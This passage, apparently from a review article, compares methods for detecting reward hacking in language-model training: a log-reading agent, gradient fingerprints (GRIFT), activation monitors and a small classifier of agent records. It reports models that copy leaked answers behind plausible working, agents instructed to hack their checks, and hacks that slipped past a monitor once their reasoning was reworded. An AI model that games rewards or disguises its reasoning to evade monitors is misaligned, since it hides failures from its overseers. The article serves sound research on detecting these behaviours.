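Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found a hack in every run when given the same log, but its total error was between 198 and 420 steps, depending on the language model it used. It sometimes mistook another trend for the planted one. One version dated the fixed layout to step 121 because the responses were gaining formatting. Another dated self-praise on HealthBench to step 158, about 300 steps too early, because the responses were getting longer.

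Mistakes like these matter because all six test runs contained a hack. The results therefore show how well the agent can tell when hacking occurred, but not how often it would flag a run without hacking. A flag is strong evidence of hacking only if such false alarms are rare.

The agent also had the complete log, including late responses in which the shortcut was obvious. A team that wants to stop a run soon after the onset would have less evidence. The late responses can also be misleading. In a preliminary trial with a different language model, the agent compared only the first and last steps and reported an onset at step 631 for a hack that began around step 116.

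The agent can also date a problem correctly but misidentify it. It dated the specific words on HealthBench to within five steps, but called the problem "length inflation". A team that trusted this label might penalise long answers and leave the real preference in place.

### When the text looks honest

Some hacks are hard to find by reading what a model writes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a flawed evaluator that scores a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same. Training on those scores does not favour the valid proof, and the model may learn to write arguments that look convincing.

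Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) created this problem deliberately in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They hid the correct answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. The model learned to use the hidden answer while writing plausible working. After training, it answered 67.9 per cent of test problems correctly with the hidden answers present, but it actually solved only 5.7 per cent.

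They checked this by swapping the correct hidden answer for a wrong one. They counted the original response as honest if the model still gave the right answer, and as a hack if it now failed. Anyone who knows about the leak can run this test or remove the leak. Their detector, GRIFT, is for cases where nobody knows what the shortcut is.

GRIFT uses gradients. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, the gradient

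$$g(x,y) = \nabla_\phi \Big[-\sum_t \log p_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

shows how the weights $\phi$ would have to change to make the response more or less likely, one token $y_t$ at a time. The idea is that copying an answer and working it out involve different computations, so their gradients should differ even if the two responses read alike. The method has three stages:

1. It adds a small set of extra weights to the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, and computes the gradient for those weights only.
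2. It compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers, called a fingerprint, and scales all fingerprints to the same length.
3. It sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and judges which cluster is more honest. Every other response then gets a score based on its distance from the two centres.

The researchers measured accuracy by the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that are flagged). GRIFT scored around 80 per cent on coding problems and on multiple-choice logic questions, where the shortcut was to guess. TRACE, an earlier method that cuts the model's reasoning short and checks whether the model can already give the right answer, scored about 60 per cent on both. A language model that read the responses scored about 40 per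 cent on logic and 10 per cent on code. On the mathematics problems, GRIFT also detected hacking at the earliest checkpoints, when the other two methods scored at most 53 and 43 per cent.

An F1 score needs to be compared with the score a detector would get by flagging every response. By step 30 of the logic run, 78 per cent of responses were hacks. If F1 treats hacks as the positive class, flagging every response would then give a precision of 0.78, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.88. GRIFT's early results are therefore more informative than its later ones. GRIFT also becomes less accurate once more than 90 per cent of responses are hacks, because its clustering tends to produce groups of similar size and so puts many hacks in the honest cluster.

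Even before that, the clusters mix honest responses with hacks. On the coding problems, the language model judged at least 94 per cent of the central responses in the honest cluster to be honest. According to the test with altered hints, only 55 to 59 per cent of the responses in that cluster were honest, compared with about 9 per cent in the other cluster. GRIFT did separate the two kinds of response, but a team that took the label "honest" literally would accept many hacks.

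### Activations

A detector can also work while the model is still writing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) used *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally for each token.

They fine-tuned two versions of each of three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then passed the activations from the last four layers through a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to estimate whether a token came from the ordinary version or the hacking one. The monitor averages these estimates over all tokens and layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

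Wilhelm and colleagues then trained new versions on mixtures in which 5 to 90 per cent of the examples showed hacking. The monitor had not been trained on these versions, but its average estimate generally rose with the share of hacking examples. The researchers also compared its classifications with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers, and the F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.96 for all versions trained on at least some hacking.

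High F1 scores may again be partly due to how common hacks were. If GPT-4o judged 90 per cent of a model's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer from that model would score 0.95. This matters here because the classifier learned to recognise which version of the model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was a hack, and the two versions could differ in tone or length as well as honesty.

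Averaging over tokens can also hide a brief hack. If 10 per cent of the tokens have an estimate of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, the average is only 0.18. In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end, so a monitor that stopped early would work better on Llama.

All the hacking came from one dataset of examples. A shortcut that a model discovers by itself during reinforcement learning could leave different traces, and this experiment did not test whether the monitor would detect them.

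### What an agent does, without what it says

An agent's commands should be harder to disguise than its explanations, because the commands carry out the hack. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) tested a detector with and without the explanations. It used Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of AI agents performing command-line tasks. Terminal-Wrench's creators produced the hacked examples by telling agents to hack, then removing that instruction and rewriting the agents' messages to hide it. The honest examples include runs in which agents received the same instruction but did not earn a reward by hacking.

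The detector is a network of only 14 million parameters, trained on a laptop. It turns each record into a point on a sphere. Training moves two points further apart the more their records differ on three labels: whether the agent earned a reward, whether it hacked, and whether it had been told to hack. A simple classifier then separates the records that contain hacks from those that don't.

The table compares this network with language-model judges from the original benchmark, which used a larger test set. The last column gives the share of hacks each detector catches when it wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest records.

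| Detector | AUROC | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, with reasoning | 94.7% | 83% |
| Same network, reasoning removed for the test | 62.1% | 9% |
| Small network trained without reasoning | 76.3% | 23% |
| Language-model judges, with reasoning | 94.7% | 62% |
| Language-model judges, without reasoning | 91.7% | 44% |

The small network depends heavily on what agents write about their actions, and it performs worse when that text is removed. Training it without the text recovers part of the drop, mainly because it learns to detect commands that inspect the program checking the task. The language-model judges do much better than the small network from commands and output alone, so the network evidently misses useful information in them.

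Written reasoning is also easier to disguise. Belenky and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language, and 7 of them then escaped detection. In another test, changing a single token in an artificial sequence raised the detector's estimated chance of hacking from 0.3 to 88 per cent. The records come from only three agent models.

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is a problem if hacks are rare. Among 10,000 records with 100 hacks, the version that reads the reasoning would catch 83 hacks and raise 495 false alarms, so only one alarm in seven would be real. Without the reasoning, about one alarm in 23 would be real.

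Watching a whole training run is easier, because a team can follow the share of flagged records instead of investigating each alarm. If hacks grew from 1 to 20 per cent of records, the share flagged by the version with reasoning would rise from 6 to about 21 per cent. Without reasoning, it would rise from 5.2 to 8.6 per cent, which is still detectable over several thousand records. A team could plot this share with the learning curve, provided the detector's error rates stayed about the same while the agent changed.

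### What each detector takes as known

The detectors can't be ranked from these results because Polynomaly scores policies, the log-reading agent identifies when hacking starts, and the others classify single responses or records, all on different tasks. Comparing what someone has to know before using each detector is more useful.

| Detector | What it reads | What it takes as known |
|---|---|---|
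| Polynomaly baselines | Action probabilities | One acceptable policy |
| Log-reading agent | Responses and scores from a whole run | The marking criteria, and a language model's idea of a shortcut |
| GRIFT | Gradients | A language model's verdicts on 32 responses per checkpoint |
| Activation monitor | Activations | One model trained to hack and one that was not |
| Small network for agent records | Reasoning, commands and output | Thousands of labelled records |

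The last two methods need examples of hacking in advance, so they suit a team that expects familiar hacks and wants a cheap check on every response. The log-reading agent needs no examples and can find shortcuts that nobody predicted, so it is the better choice for a new reward. It cost about five cents per run in the CHERRL tests.

All five rely on a judgement about what people want, which even a full training log cannot provide. The log-reading agent is right in CHERRL because it assumes, sensibly, that blessings don't make medical answers better. A reader who makes that assumption can find the blessings in the logged responses, but not in the curve, which shows only that scores went up.

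Teams may also want to use a detector to improve the model. Wang, Pham and colleagues sampled new responses from a partly hacked mathematics model, discarded those that GRIFT flagged and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The share of problems it really solved rose from 30.5 to 37.1 per cent. Choosing the responses at random gave 32.0 per cent, and a model trained without the leak reached 48.4 per cent. They applied the filter only once, so the model had little chance to adapt to it, but a detector can lose its value if it becomes part of the training target.
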